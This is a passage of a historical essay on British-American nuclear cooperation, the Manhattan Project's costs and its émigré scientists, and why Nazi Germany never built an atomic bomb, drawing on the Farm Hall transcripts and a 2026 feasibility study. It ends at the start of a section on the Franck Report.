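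In June 1942, Churchill met Roosevelt at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and proposed in person that Britain and the United States pool all their information and work on equal terms. Accounts of Roosevelt's answer differ. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), the two leaders agreed on unrestricted sharing but did not write it down. Lee thinks Roosevelt was no longer interested in an equal partnership. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks says that no official record of their substance has come to light. The officials who ran the American project could therefore say they knew of no policy of unrestricted sharing.

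That summer Anderson warned that British knowledge was fast losing its value and that "unless we capitalise it quickly" the Americans would outstrip Britain. In August he sent written proposals for a merger, but the US Army was taking over the project and the Americans put off a decision. In September Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had just become a general, took charge. He imposed strict security, and soon the two countries were exchanging information on little except gaseous diffusion and heavy water.

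By December James Conant, Bush's deputy on the project, wanted to exclude the British from most of it. In a letter of 14 December, reproduced in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012), he argued that the only reason for allies to share military secrets is to help win the war they are fighting. Britain was not going to produce uranium-235 or plutonium during the war, so in his view telling the British how to do it would not help.

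Bush's report, dated the next day, made the same argument in much the same words. It recommended giving each country only the information it could use during the war. The British could still discuss the diffusion plant and basic plutonium research, but would learn nothing about the design of the plutonium plants or about the bomb laboratory. Bush also considered what Britain and Canada could do in response. Losing the results of the British diffusion tests would hinder the American plant only slightly. Canada could withhold heavy water, which would slow the work without crippling it, and uranium ore, which worried him more.

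Bush's report also described the émigré physicist Hans von Halban, who had escaped from France with the heavy water, as perhaps the person in either country who had thought most about using it in a nuclear reactor. Bush wrote that the United States would benefit from the knowledge of Halban's group, but that losing the group would not do fatal harm. The British were then moving the group to Canada, where Groves denied it most American information. Its first reactor, which Halban's colleague Lew Kowarski built, started up in September 1945, nearly three years after the first American one and too late for the war. In 1940 Halban and Kowarski had as much relevant experience as almost anyone, but in Canada they were short of heavy water and had no large industrial programme behind them.

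Churchill spent the first half of 1943 trying to reverse the policy. On 16 February he complained to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, that the American War Department wanted news of British experiments while refusing to give any about its own (Churchill, 1943, *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*). Hopkins asked him what exactly the misunderstanding was. The State Department's *List of papers* includes two long British replies on 27 February, a reminder on 20 March, and an enquiry in April from the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden. Hopkins promised Eden a full answer by the following Monday but seems never to have sent it (Hopkins, 1943, *The President's Special Assistant (Hopkins) to the British Foreign Secretary (Eden)*).

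### The Quebec Agreement

Bush and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, met Churchill in London in July 1943. Fakley says the meeting cleared up several misunderstandings and led to a British draft of an agreement. Lee thinks it achieved less, and that Churchill still had to settle the matter with Roosevelt at their conference in Quebec. In her account, Roosevelt restored cooperation in return for a military concession, Churchill's consent to an American commander for the Normandy landings.

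Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. The agreement called it "improvident" to build large plants on both sides of the Atlantic, and acknowledged that the United States was bearing far more of the expense. Churchill therefore gave up any claim to post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

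The veto over use was a large concession to a country with no plants, but the terms on information were less generous. Scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange ideas fully, but sharing information about large plants required "ad hoc arrangements" approved by the committee. Groves's biographer Robert Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, points out that this wording allowed Groves to go on withholding what he wanted to. James Chadwick, who led the British mission, visited the plutonium works at Hanford once, and the other British scientists hardly saw it.

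When cooperation resumed, the British handed over a pile of their reports, and Groves gave them the progress report he had just sent to Roosevelt. The scale of the American project staggered the British. Its estimated total cost had already passed $1 billion, while Britain was spending about £500,000 (roughly $2 million) on its project in 1943. The Manhattan Project spent that much in January 1943 alone, its cheapest month of the year.

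Chadwick decided that the British should drop the idea of a wartime project at home and help the Americans. Almost all British work on uranium-235 and the bomb stopped, according to *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008). About 35 scientists joined Ernest Lawrence's isotope separation work at Berkeley, where Mark Oliphant led the British team, and 19 went to Los Alamos. Others joined the American diffusion project but had all left by autumn 1944. Although Franz Simon's diffusion method had been the most developed part of the British programme, the British had little to do with building the American diffusion plant.

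### What the money bought

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent $1,889.6 million on the project, according to a cost study by Brookings, a Washington research institute. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, works out where it went:

- Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the uranium separation plants, took 63%.
- Hanford in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, took 21%.
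- Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs, took 4%.

Research and development elsewhere took another 4%. Most of the well-known émigrés worked at Los Alamos or in university laboratories, which together accounted for less than a tenth of the spending. These shares show how much the project needed besides calculations, but they do not measure importance, because a cheap calculation can determine whether an expensive plant works. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

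The rising cost of isotope separation shows how little anyone could have known about it in advance. The estimates below are for gaseous diffusion. The MAUD figure of £5 million is about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate.

| Date | Source | Plant | Uranium-235 per day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee | British design | 1 kg | about $20 million |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences (1941) | British design | 1 kg | $50 million |
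| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Columbia University design | 1 kg | $27 million |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Columbia University design | 10 kg | $80 million |
| December 1942 | Bush | American design | 1 kg | $150 million |
| End of 1945 | Brookings | K-25 at Oak Ridge, as built | – | $512 million |

The Academy's committee estimated in its summary that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, whichever method was used. It expected the other costs of making bombs to add around $30 million.

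The American committee estimated that a plant of the British design would cost two and a half times MAUD's figure for the same output, one kilogram a day. A year later, the estimate for an American plant of that output had risen to $150 million. K-25 cost more than three times as much, at $512 million, of which $458 million was for building it and $54 million for running it. This last comparison is looser because the K-25 total includes running costs and is not for a plant producing exactly one kilogram a day. K-25 cost as much as about eighteen of the battleships with which Frisch and Peierls had compared a separation plant in 1940.

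The estimate for the entire programme also rose, from about $400 million in Bush's report to nearly $1,900 million. The early increases came partly because scientists had raised their estimate of the material needed for an effective bomb from 5–10 kilograms to about 25, which required larger plants. Britain would have found it very hard to absorb such increases halfway through a war. For the United States, the final bill was less than 1% of the cost of the war and just under a third of what the country spent on tanks.

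The Americans more or less kept to their timetable by spending several times what they had planned. In November 1941 the Academy's committee thought that bombs might be available in significant quantity within three or four years if the government made every possible effort. Bush reported a good chance of production by the middle of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945.

Much of the money went to building several kinds of plant at once, because nobody knew which would work. The Academy had recommended this in 1941. By the end of 1942 Bush had cut back the centrifuge method, but he did not think it safe to choose among diffusion, plutonium, and Lawrence's electromagnetic method, which separates isotopes by bending a beam of charged atoms in a magnetic field. A review committee of industrial engineers doubted that Lawrence's method would be practical on a large scale and recommended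 only a $10 million pilot plant. The Army built a full-sized plant anyway, Y-12, which cost $478 million, nearly as much as K-25. A poorer host would probably have had to choose one method, and could easily have chosen the wrong one.

American companies supplied experience that no university had. The physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the project, in the chapter *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, describes how the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg created a subsidiary to plan and build the diffusion plant. The company Carbide and Carbon later took over the Columbia laboratory where the research had begun.

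Companies were also wary of the risk. In his report, Bush mentioned a very slight chance that a plutonium plant could destroy all life over a large area, and a greater chance of injury claims years later. Only a state could promise to cover all such losses, and Bush asked Roosevelt to let the government do so in place of the contractors.

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives peak employment as 125,310, in June 1944. Los Alamos and its related sites had a couple of thousand of these workers. Lee gives the number at Los Alamos as about 125,000, which is the total for the whole project. Simon had expected a British separation plant to need some 1,200 workers. Oak Ridge, with all its plants, employed close to 75,000 at its height.

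Peak employment understates the labour involved, because people kept leaving. On average about 20% of Hanford's construction workers left each month, most of them by resigning because of illness, poor conditions or another job. A government that could not replace a fifth of a workforce every month would have fallen behind schedule. The project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that close to half a million people, or about one American in 250, had worked on it by August 1945. Few of these workers knew what they were making.

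### Émigrés at Chicago

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *List of European Refugees* names 39 refugees who were involved with the Manhattan Project. Fewer than 39 were émigré scientists, because the list includes Enrico Fermi's two young children, a Belgian mining executive, and Isidor Rabi, who had grown up in New York. Émigré scientists were a tiny part of a workforce of half a million, but several held positions in which one person's judgement affected everyone else's work.

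The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, under the American physicist Arthur Compton, had to work out how to make plutonium in a reactor, then called a pile. Fermi's team built the first one from uranium and graphite under the stands of the university's football field, and it produced a self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Fermi was an Italian citizen, and the United States classed him as an enemy alien until that October, yet he was in charge of the laboratory's central experiment. In Britain, the same status had kept refugees out of secret laboratories.

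Leo Szilard had worked with Fermi on the design at Columbia, and the two continued in Chicago. Much of Szilard's contribution was to press manufacturers for graphite and uranium pure enough to use, since traces of other elements can absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. He was good at seeing what would be needed next. He was also impatient with Army security, and he and Groves came to dislike each other intensely.

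Eugene Wigner, who had divided his time between Berlin and Princeton until 1933, led the group that designed the much larger reactors for Hanford. His training as a chemical engineer was unusual for a theoretical physicist and very useful for this work. Producing the plutonium required both Wigner's group and the chemical company DuPont, which turned the design into a working plant. Wigner found DuPont slow and overcautious, but its engineers had left room for more fuel than the physicists thought necessary. When the first Hanford reactor unexpectedly shut down in September 1944, adding fuel in that space got it running properly.

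James Franck directed the chemists at the Chicago laboratory. He had moved to the university in 1938 and was still studying photosynthesis. In his wartime job, his experience of running a large research group was more useful than any particular theory.

### Émigrés at Los Alamos

Robert Oppenheimer, the director, put Hans Bethe in charge of the Theoretical Division, which did the calculations for the bomb. Bethe's deputy was Victor Weisskopf, a Jewish physicist from Vienna who had found university posts scarce once the Nazis came to power. Weisskopf led the work of predicting the first explosion's effects, including how much light it would give off and whether it would cause fallout.

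Edward Teller also worked there, but he was more interested in a fusion bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody built until after the war. He was reluctant to do the detailed calculations Bethe wanted for the fission bomb. Rudolf Peierls took over much of that work after he arrived with the British mission, and led a group in the division. John von Neumann, a leading authority on the mathematics of explosions, visited as a consultant and had an important part in developing the plutonium bomb.

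Otto Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, which he and Peierls had badly underestimated in 1940. Lee considers these experiments exceptionally important because they made it unnecessary to test the uranium bomb before using it. Oak Ridge supplied Frisch in New Mexico with far more uranium than the tiny amounts he had worked with in Birmingham.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, about two-thirds of the Theoretical Division's leaders in May 1945 were Jewish, but not all of them were refugees. Of the eight leading figures whom the laboratory profiles, Bethe, Weisskopf, Peierls and George Placzek, a physicist from Moravia, were émigrés from Nazi persecution. Richard Feynman, Robert Serber and Joseph Hirschfelder were American, and von Neumann had come to the United States for an ordinary job. Some of the Americans had faced antisemitism at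 home. Berkeley's physics department, for example, had refused Serber a post because its chairman thought one Jew on the faculty was enough.

Outside the Theoretical Division, émigrés were less prominent. The Italians Emilio Segrè and Bruno Rossi, who had lost their posts under Mussolini's racial laws, led experimental groups. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of explosives, was born in Kyiv but left after the Russian Revolution and had lived in the United States since the 1920s. Groves, Oppenheimer, Compton and Lawrence were born in America. Émigrés greatly influenced the physics, but they did not choose the sites, award the contracts or divide the budget.

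### How much the British mission mattered

Refugees also made up a large part of the mission Britain sent to Los Alamos. Of its 19 members, Frisch, Peierls, Placzek and Klaus Fuchs, who was secretly passing information to the Soviet Union, were clearly émigrés. Joseph Rotblat, the Polish physicist whom the war had stranded in Liverpool, is a borderline case. Lee also counts Egon Bretscher, but he came from Switzerland, which was not under German rule. Three of the six members who headed joint British and American groups were émigrés (Frisch, Peierls and Placzek).

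The mission's British-born members made important contributions, as did the refugees. William Penney, an expert on blast waves, sat on a five-person committee that helped direct the laboratory's programme. James Tuck made an important suggestion for the plutonium bomb.

After the bombing of Japan in August 1945, Groves thanked Chadwick for the British mission's "great contributions". But in his 1963 memoirs he called the British merely "helpful" and could not recall any direct contribution to the success of the bomb. The project's official history went further, calling the British contribution "in no sense vital" and its technical and engineering part "practically nil". Norris thinks Groves was strongly prejudiced against the British. National pride also affected accounts on both sides, and Lee finds that British writers have tended to exaggerate their country's role as much as Americans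 have played it down.

Fakley reports a more defensible version of Groves's view, in which the British contributed substantially but the Americans could have managed without them. "Practically nil" is harsh but not absurd as a description of the British contribution to engineering and production, since the British built none of the plants and hardly saw some of them. It is wrong about Los Alamos, where a British mission of 19 people supplied six group leaders. Wellerstein also concludes that Conant was wrong to think the British had nothing to offer.

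Lee judges that the United States would have built a bomb before Germany even without British support. This is a convincing but modest claim, because Germany never came close to building one. She doubts that the American bomb would have been ready by August 1945 without British participation, which matters more because the war ended that month. The MAUD report probably saved more time than the mission did, since it reached Bush when the American programme was drifting, while the mission arrived when the plants were already under construction.

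Lee's conclusion is about Britain and does not cover the émigrés already in the United States. Fermi, Szilard, Wigner, Franck, Bethe, Teller and Weisskopf would have been there with or without the British mission, and removing them as well would be a much bigger change. The effect would probably have differed between the uranium and plutonium bombs. Americans led the research on both main methods of separating uranium, so the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima might not have been delayed much. The plutonium bomb needed reactors, which depended far more on Fermi and Wigner. American physicists could presumably have built the reactors eventually, but the first one at Hanford started only ten months before the plutonium test in July 1945. A delay of even a few months in Chicago could have left the United States without a plutonium bomb when the war ended.

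## Why Germany did not build a bomb

The German uranium project never employed as many as a hundred people and ended the war without a working reactor, although many of the émigrés at Chicago and Los Alamos believed they were in a close race with Germany. Hitler's expulsion of Jewish physicists is at best a small part of why Germany did not build a bomb, though it is a popular explanation. Central Square Theater's *The Nazis and The Atomic Bomb*, for example, blames their exodus together with the regime's anti-intellectualism.

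### The uranium project, 1939 to 1941

In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the Army Ordnance Office that nuclear fission might provide a powerful explosive. Harteck had succeeded Otto Stern, who left in 1933, so the dismissals had not left that post empty. He later said he had been short of research money. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, describe how the army set up a small nuclear section under Kurt Diebner, a physicist on its staff. Just before the war it also took over a civilian group that was already studying uranium.

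Diebner ran the administration, but Werner Heisenberg had far more standing among the scientists. In reports of December 1939 and February 1940, Heisenberg worked out that a reactor could run on natural uranium if heavy water or very pure carbon slowed the neutrons, and that only almost pure uranium-235 would explode. He was right about the explosive but for the wrong reason, because he pictured a bomb as a reactor running out of control on slowed neutrons. A real bomb depends on fast neutrons.

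The work was spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities, and about three-quarters of it was basic science, such as measuring how nuclei absorb neutrons. Only one industrial company took part, to refine the uranium. Harteck tried to separate the isotopes with Klaus Clusius's thermal diffusion tube, the method Frisch and Peierls had recommended to the British. It worked badly with uranium hexafluoride, and in the autumn of 1941 he turned to centrifuges. Shortages and air raids then delayed the centrifuge work.

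The army chose heavy water over carbon for its reactors. Recent work cited in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) found that a measurement by the physicist Walther Bothe, which many writers have called faulty and blamed for this choice, was correct because German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite. The only large heavy-water plant was in occupied Norway, and at first it made just 10 kilograms a month.

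In the spring of 1940 Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) to slow neutrons. He asked for all the uranium available, but Diebner and Heisenberg sent him only 185 kilograms of uranium oxide, and the experiment failed. By a recent calculation, he needed at least 12 tonnes for a self-sustaining reaction. Two years later in Leipzig, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel measured about 1% more neutrons coming out of a pile than their source put in, which meant that a larger pile of the same design should sustain a chain reaction. Döpel's team consisted of his wife, who was a lawyer, and one technician.

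### The decisions of 1942

In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, the army decided to concentrate on weapons that could produce results within about nine months. Uranium research could not, and early in 1942 the army handed the project back to a civilian body, the Reich Research Council.

The scientists now had to persuade politicians to keep funding their work, which they wanted to continue partly because it kept them out of the front line. The historian Mark Walker describes a talk in which Heisenberg told political leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium, which the Germans called "element 94", would be unimaginably powerful explosives. He argued that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, but did not promise to deliver one during the war.

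Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the scientists and several generals in June 1942. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, the scientists told him that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. Speer gave up on a bomb for the current war but kept supporting the research. The introduction to the transcript is therefore wrong to say that the government scrapped the project. Speer offered to build cyclotrons, the particle accelerators needed to study plutonium, as large as the American ones, but Heisenberg declined, saying that German physicists lacked the experience. The work continued at laboratory scale until 1945, and the last reactor experiment came close to a self-sustaining reaction.

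### What the regime spent on rockets

Popp and de Klerk estimate that the project cost about 10 million marks in total between 1939 and 1945, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The V-2, the rocket that Germany fired at London and Antwerp from September 1944, cost about 2 billion marks, or 200 times as much. Some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and other forced labourers worked on the rocket.

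The German rocket programme cost two billion marks, or about $800 million. This was 40% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, and the German economy was about 44% of the size of the American one, so the two programmes were about equally heavy burdens. The regime also did not insist on good value. The historian Michael Neufeld, interviewed in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), calls the V-2 an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb on a city. The V-2 killed about 5,000 people, and at least 10,000 prisoners died because of the rocket programme.

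A general lack of money cannot explain why the uranium project stayed so small, since Germany also funded a rocket program. The rocket's backers had a much easier case to make. The army had supported Wernher von Braun's rocket research since 1932, and Hitler approved production after a successful flight in October 1942. The uranium scientists had only a 1% increase in neutrons to show him. Politicians could also watch a rocket take off, whereas nobody could test a small version of an atomic bomb.

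### Did the expulsions cost Hitler the bomb?

The physicists who stayed in Germany did rather well in reactor physics, which is evidence against the expulsions being the main reason Germany did not build a bomb. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, realised in the summer of 1940 that a reactor would produce a new element that could serve as an explosive. He had the wrong element, but learned the right one from an American article within weeks. Two Manhattan Project physicists who later reviewed the German reactor work judged it "in no way inferior to ours".

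Nazi ideology did less damage to the project than one might expect. Supporters of "Aryan physics" had attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as Jewish, and Heisenberg for teaching them. Moment's *The Failure of Aryan Physics* (2024), a review of Walker's latest book, recounts that Heisenberg's mother passed a letter of complaint to the mother of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. The SS investigated Heisenberg and cleared him, and his side eventually won by arguing that Germans could use Einstein's physics while rejecting Einstein himself.

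The regime also wasted the skills of people it had not expelled. In 1941 the army drafted ten of the younger staff at the main Berlin institute, including almost all the doctoral students working on uranium.

Popp and de Klerk accept that the loss of Jewish colleagues left German discussions of the bomb thinner, but they warn against overstating the effect. They argue that the project never required more than the remaining scientists could do. This is true but a little circular, because without the expulsions the project might have included people with more ambitious ideas and so might have attempted more.

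### A short war, or scientists who held back?

In his short account for PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, Walker argues that until late 1941 Germany was winning and seemed to need no new weapons. When the conflict became a war of attrition, the army asked its scientists for the first time when it could expect a bomb. They answered, cautiously and correctly, that a bomb would take a great deal of money and could not come soon, and the army reasonably chose to keep the research at laboratory scale. Walker thinks that Heisenberg and most of his colleagues neither resisted Hitler nor pushed as hard as they could have.

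German leaders expected to win soon in 1940 and were desperate for quick results by 1942, so a four-year project would have looked unattractive both times. That is enough for Walker's account, which doesn't really need historians' older belief that the regime had deliberately planned its economy for short wars. Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority* treats that belief as one that had recently lost general acceptance.

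In the PBS account, Walker writes that Germany did not lack the scientists, resources or will, and that its leaders simply did not try. In his more recent summary for the Deutsches Museum, he agrees with Heisenberg that Germany could not have built nuclear weapons during the war. These statements are compatible only if "resources" means money and labour in general, which the regime found for the V-2, and not the particular plants a bomb required.

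Another group of writers gives more weight to the scientists' wishes. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939*, Heisenberg was relieved that the decision of 1942 spared him the choice between building a bomb and risking his life by refusing. Popp and de Klerk went much further in 2023, listing twelve peculiarities of the project, nearly all of which slowed it down. For instance, Germany took 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from occupied Belgium, but none of it went to the physicists. The rival groups never pooled their heavy water for one large experiment. Heisenberg said after the war that he had opposed Harteck's big experiment because he feared it would lead to a crash programme. Popp and de Klerk conclude that so many delays cannot be a coincidence and that "there must have been a strategy".

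The inference is weak because a project with few staff, little money and bad management would also produce a long list of delays, and people who look for oddities will find them. Fear could explain much of the rest. Abraham Esau, who coordinated the research for a time, warned colleagues not to talk too much about a bomb, because they might end up behind barbed wire if they failed to deliver one. A scientist who kept quiet for that reason was protecting himself and may have had no objection to the weapon.

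Not all the scientists held back. Walker describes how, in the last months of the war, a small group under Diebner tested a device that used ordinary explosives to try to set off nuclear reactions. It is unclear whether the test produced any.

### What the scientists said at Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, Weizsäcker, Harteck and Otto Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house with microphones hidden in the walls. On the evening of 6 August they heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

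Heisenberg at first did not believe the news of the American bomb. He doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn reminded him that he used to say a bomb needed very little. About a week later, Heisenberg gave the others a better but still inaccurate calculation. Popp and de Klerk take this as proof that he had never done the calculation during the war. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), attributes much of the confusion to vague news reports and the scientists' desperate wish to believe that nobody had outdone them. Popp and de Klerk's reading seems more likely, since a physicist of Heisenberg's ability who had solved the problem before should have been able to solve it again in an evening. The German army's report of early 1942 did give a fairly good range for the critical mass, but the only work on explosives it cited was the early theory of an exploding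 reactor.

The conversation then turned to whether they had wanted a bomb at all. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Weizsäcker suggested they had failed because all the physicists were against it on principle, and that they could have built a bomb if every one of them had hoped for a German victory. Hahn replied at once that he did not believe that. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, later called Weizsäcker's claim absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Bagge also recalled a meeting in September 1939 where senior physicists had said the work must be done.

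Two days after the news, they agreed on a written statement that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Max von Laue, the only one of the ten who had not worked on uranium, later called this the *Lesart*, or agreed version.

The transcripts are good evidence that the bomb astonished these men and that the story of a principled refusal took shape after Hiroshima, but they don't reliably show what anyone wanted in 1940. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the British recorded onto discs that they later wiped and reused, transcribed only the parts they thought important, and kept most of those only in English translation. The speakers were also prisoners with reputations to protect, and they contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. Different writers have quoted the transcripts to show that Heisenberg was a resister,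 an incompetent or a convinced nationalist.

### The 2026 study of what Germany could have done

Motives matter less if Germany could not have built a bomb anyway. In a study published in February 2026, Popp, de Klerk and the American physicist Cameron Reed examined whether it could have. They used the costs, staff and schedules of the Manhattan Project and the V-2 to assess which parts of the American effort Germany could have matched if everything had gone well, rather than trying to invent a realistic German bomb project.

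They assume that Germany would have needed several bombs by the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. The Manhattan Project took three years from its formal start in August 1942 to produce its first four bombs. About three years of research had come before that, and they think a well-organised programme could have shortened this earlier stage. They take the V-2 programme's 60,000 forced labourers as the largest workforce available, and assume that Germany would have had to put the plants underground to protect them from bombing.

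On these assumptions, the study rules out a uranium bomb. Oak Ridge alone cost about $1.2 billion. The study describes this as three times the cost of the V-2, Germany's largest weapons project, but at the exchange rate it gives, the figure is one and a half times. Oak Ridge also used close to 1% of American electricity by the end of the war. The same amount would have been around 3% of Germany's supply, which was perhaps bearable, but a site of that size would have been an easy target for bombers. In any case, German scientists had no working method of isotope separation to scale up. An American expert who examined their centrifuge work after the war found it well behind what the United States had reached by the end of 1943.

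Plutonium was cheaper. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost about $464 million up to the end of 1945, a little over half the cost of the V-2. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk put the cost of the first German plutonium bombs at only 100 million marks, but they spread the cost of the plants over many bombs, and a country has to build the plants before it gets the first one. Hanford's average workforce of 22,500 was also well within the limit.

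Germany would have found it much harder to get the materials. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt, so a 100-megawatt reactor would need 80 days to make the 6 kilograms for one bomb. The first American heavy-water reactor held about 6,300 kilograms of heavy water and ran at only 0.3 megawatts. At that power, making 6 kilograms of plutonium would take over 70 years. Harteck's improved process eventually raised heavy-water production to 180 kilograms a month, so filling even that small reactor would have taken almost three years. German industry made 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, while the American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge held 100 tonnes.

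Germany would then have had to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, probably in rock caverns. It had no cyclotron of its own to make the first samples for study. It controlled cyclotrons in Copenhagen and Paris, but Heisenberg and a colleague, Wolfgang Gentner, kept the project from using them. However, German engineers' expertise in shaped explosive charges might have helped with the fast, even compression that a plutonium bomb needs.

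Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could just conceivably have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a coordinated and determined effort by about the middle of 1940, and even then success would have been very unlikely. This may be too optimistic, because the American article that identified plutonium as the explosive reached Berlin only in July or August 1940. The government would have had to order a huge programme within weeks of its scientists learning that the route existed, when Germany had just defeated France and the government saw no need for such a weapon. Popp and colleagues also allow Germany four years, whereas the Allies took more than five from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the first test, even though they had far more industry and their plants were not being bombed.

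The three authors think the biggest obstacle was that Germany had no equivalent of that memorandum. Nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function and what it would do, so officials had no basis for a decision. The authors see the German bomb project as one that never started rather than one that failed.

Walker disagrees about how far behind the Germans were. He considers the two countries' projects comparable until the summer of 1942, and writes that nobody in Britain or America fully understood bomb physics by then either. Reed (2025) replies in the book review *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb* that the memorandum, the MAUD report and an American report of November 1941 had already dealt with critical mass, explosive power and the danger of the bomb going off too early. Reed is clearly right about the bomb itself, but Walker has a point about reactors, since both sides first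 measured an increase in neutrons in mid-1942.

### Would the expelled physicists have closed the gap?

Frisch and Peierls needed no rare knowledge to write the memorandum, and they had learned from many of the same teachers as the physicists who stayed in Germany. Peierls had been a student of Heisenberg, according to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*. Heisenberg could surely have written something similar, but his task was to design a reactor, and other physicists left the theory of the explosive to him.

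The expulsions probably did some harm here, because they drove out many of the theorists who might have asked what a lump of pure uranium-235 would do, or corrected Heisenberg's picture of an exploding reactor. Nobody can say how likely that was. Frisch and Peierls had spare time because Britain excluded them from radar work, and felt urgency because they feared a German bomb. Neither would have been true if Germany had kept them. Popp and colleagues write that "we will never know" whether the two were eager to be useful in a safe new country, or whether physicists in Germany were wary of helping a brutal regime.

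A German version of the memorandum might also have misdirected the army. In March 1940 it would have recommended separating uranium-235, perhaps with Clusius's tube. According to the study's own findings, this approach could not have produced a bomb in time. The plutonium route would have needed reactor designers like Eugene Wigner, who thought the Germans might have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. But Germany lacked the necessary tonnes of heavy water and uranium metal, which no theorist could have supplied. With the émigrés, Germany might have made a serious attempt at a bomb, but it would most likely have failed.

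The expulsions probably affected the Allied bomb project more than the German one. Walker doubts that the United States would have spent so much on the bomb without credible reports of a German project, and refugees who knew and respected their former colleagues were among those who feared it most. Refugees were also well placed to discover that the danger was small. Peierls, in Britain, read the German physics journals during the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs reported that the latest German papers on the subject were mostly of minor importance. But nobody could rule out that the journals were a deception, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project had too much momentum to stop.

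## Who controlled the result after 1945

Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, and the first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July, almost ten weeks later. The émigrés' work on the bomb, for which they are best known, therefore played no part in defeating the regime they had fled.

The Allies defeated Germany with conventional forces. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land, while Britain and the United States bombed German industry and invaded through France in June 1944. Émigrés helped in ways less famous than their work on the atomic bomb. They eavesdropped on captured generals, improved radar sets already in use, and served in Allied armies. The Allies would almost certainly have won without them. The bomb had been insurance against a German one, but by the time it was ready, Germany had surrendered and the American government had decided to use it against Japan.

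### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of men a day against Germany. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

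Security officers at Los Alamos had meanwhile compiled a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted most of it, but they made him promise not to tell anyone why he was going. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

Rotblat's departure may not have been purely a matter of conscience. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that Rotblat's superiors partly pushed him out. Groves was furious that French scientists on the Canadian project wanted to visit their old chief, Joliot-Curie, who was a communist. James Chadwick could calm the dispute by removing anyone who was not British from his mission, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer,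 points out in a comment on the article that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner. That delay is consistent with Rotblat's own account, which gives the news about Germany as his main reason for leaving, but both explanations could be true.

Rotblat later asked why so few others had left. Colleagues most often told him they were curious to see whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

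### The Franck Report

The strongest protests came from Chicago, where the scientists had finished most of their urgent work by the spring of 1945. Leo Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

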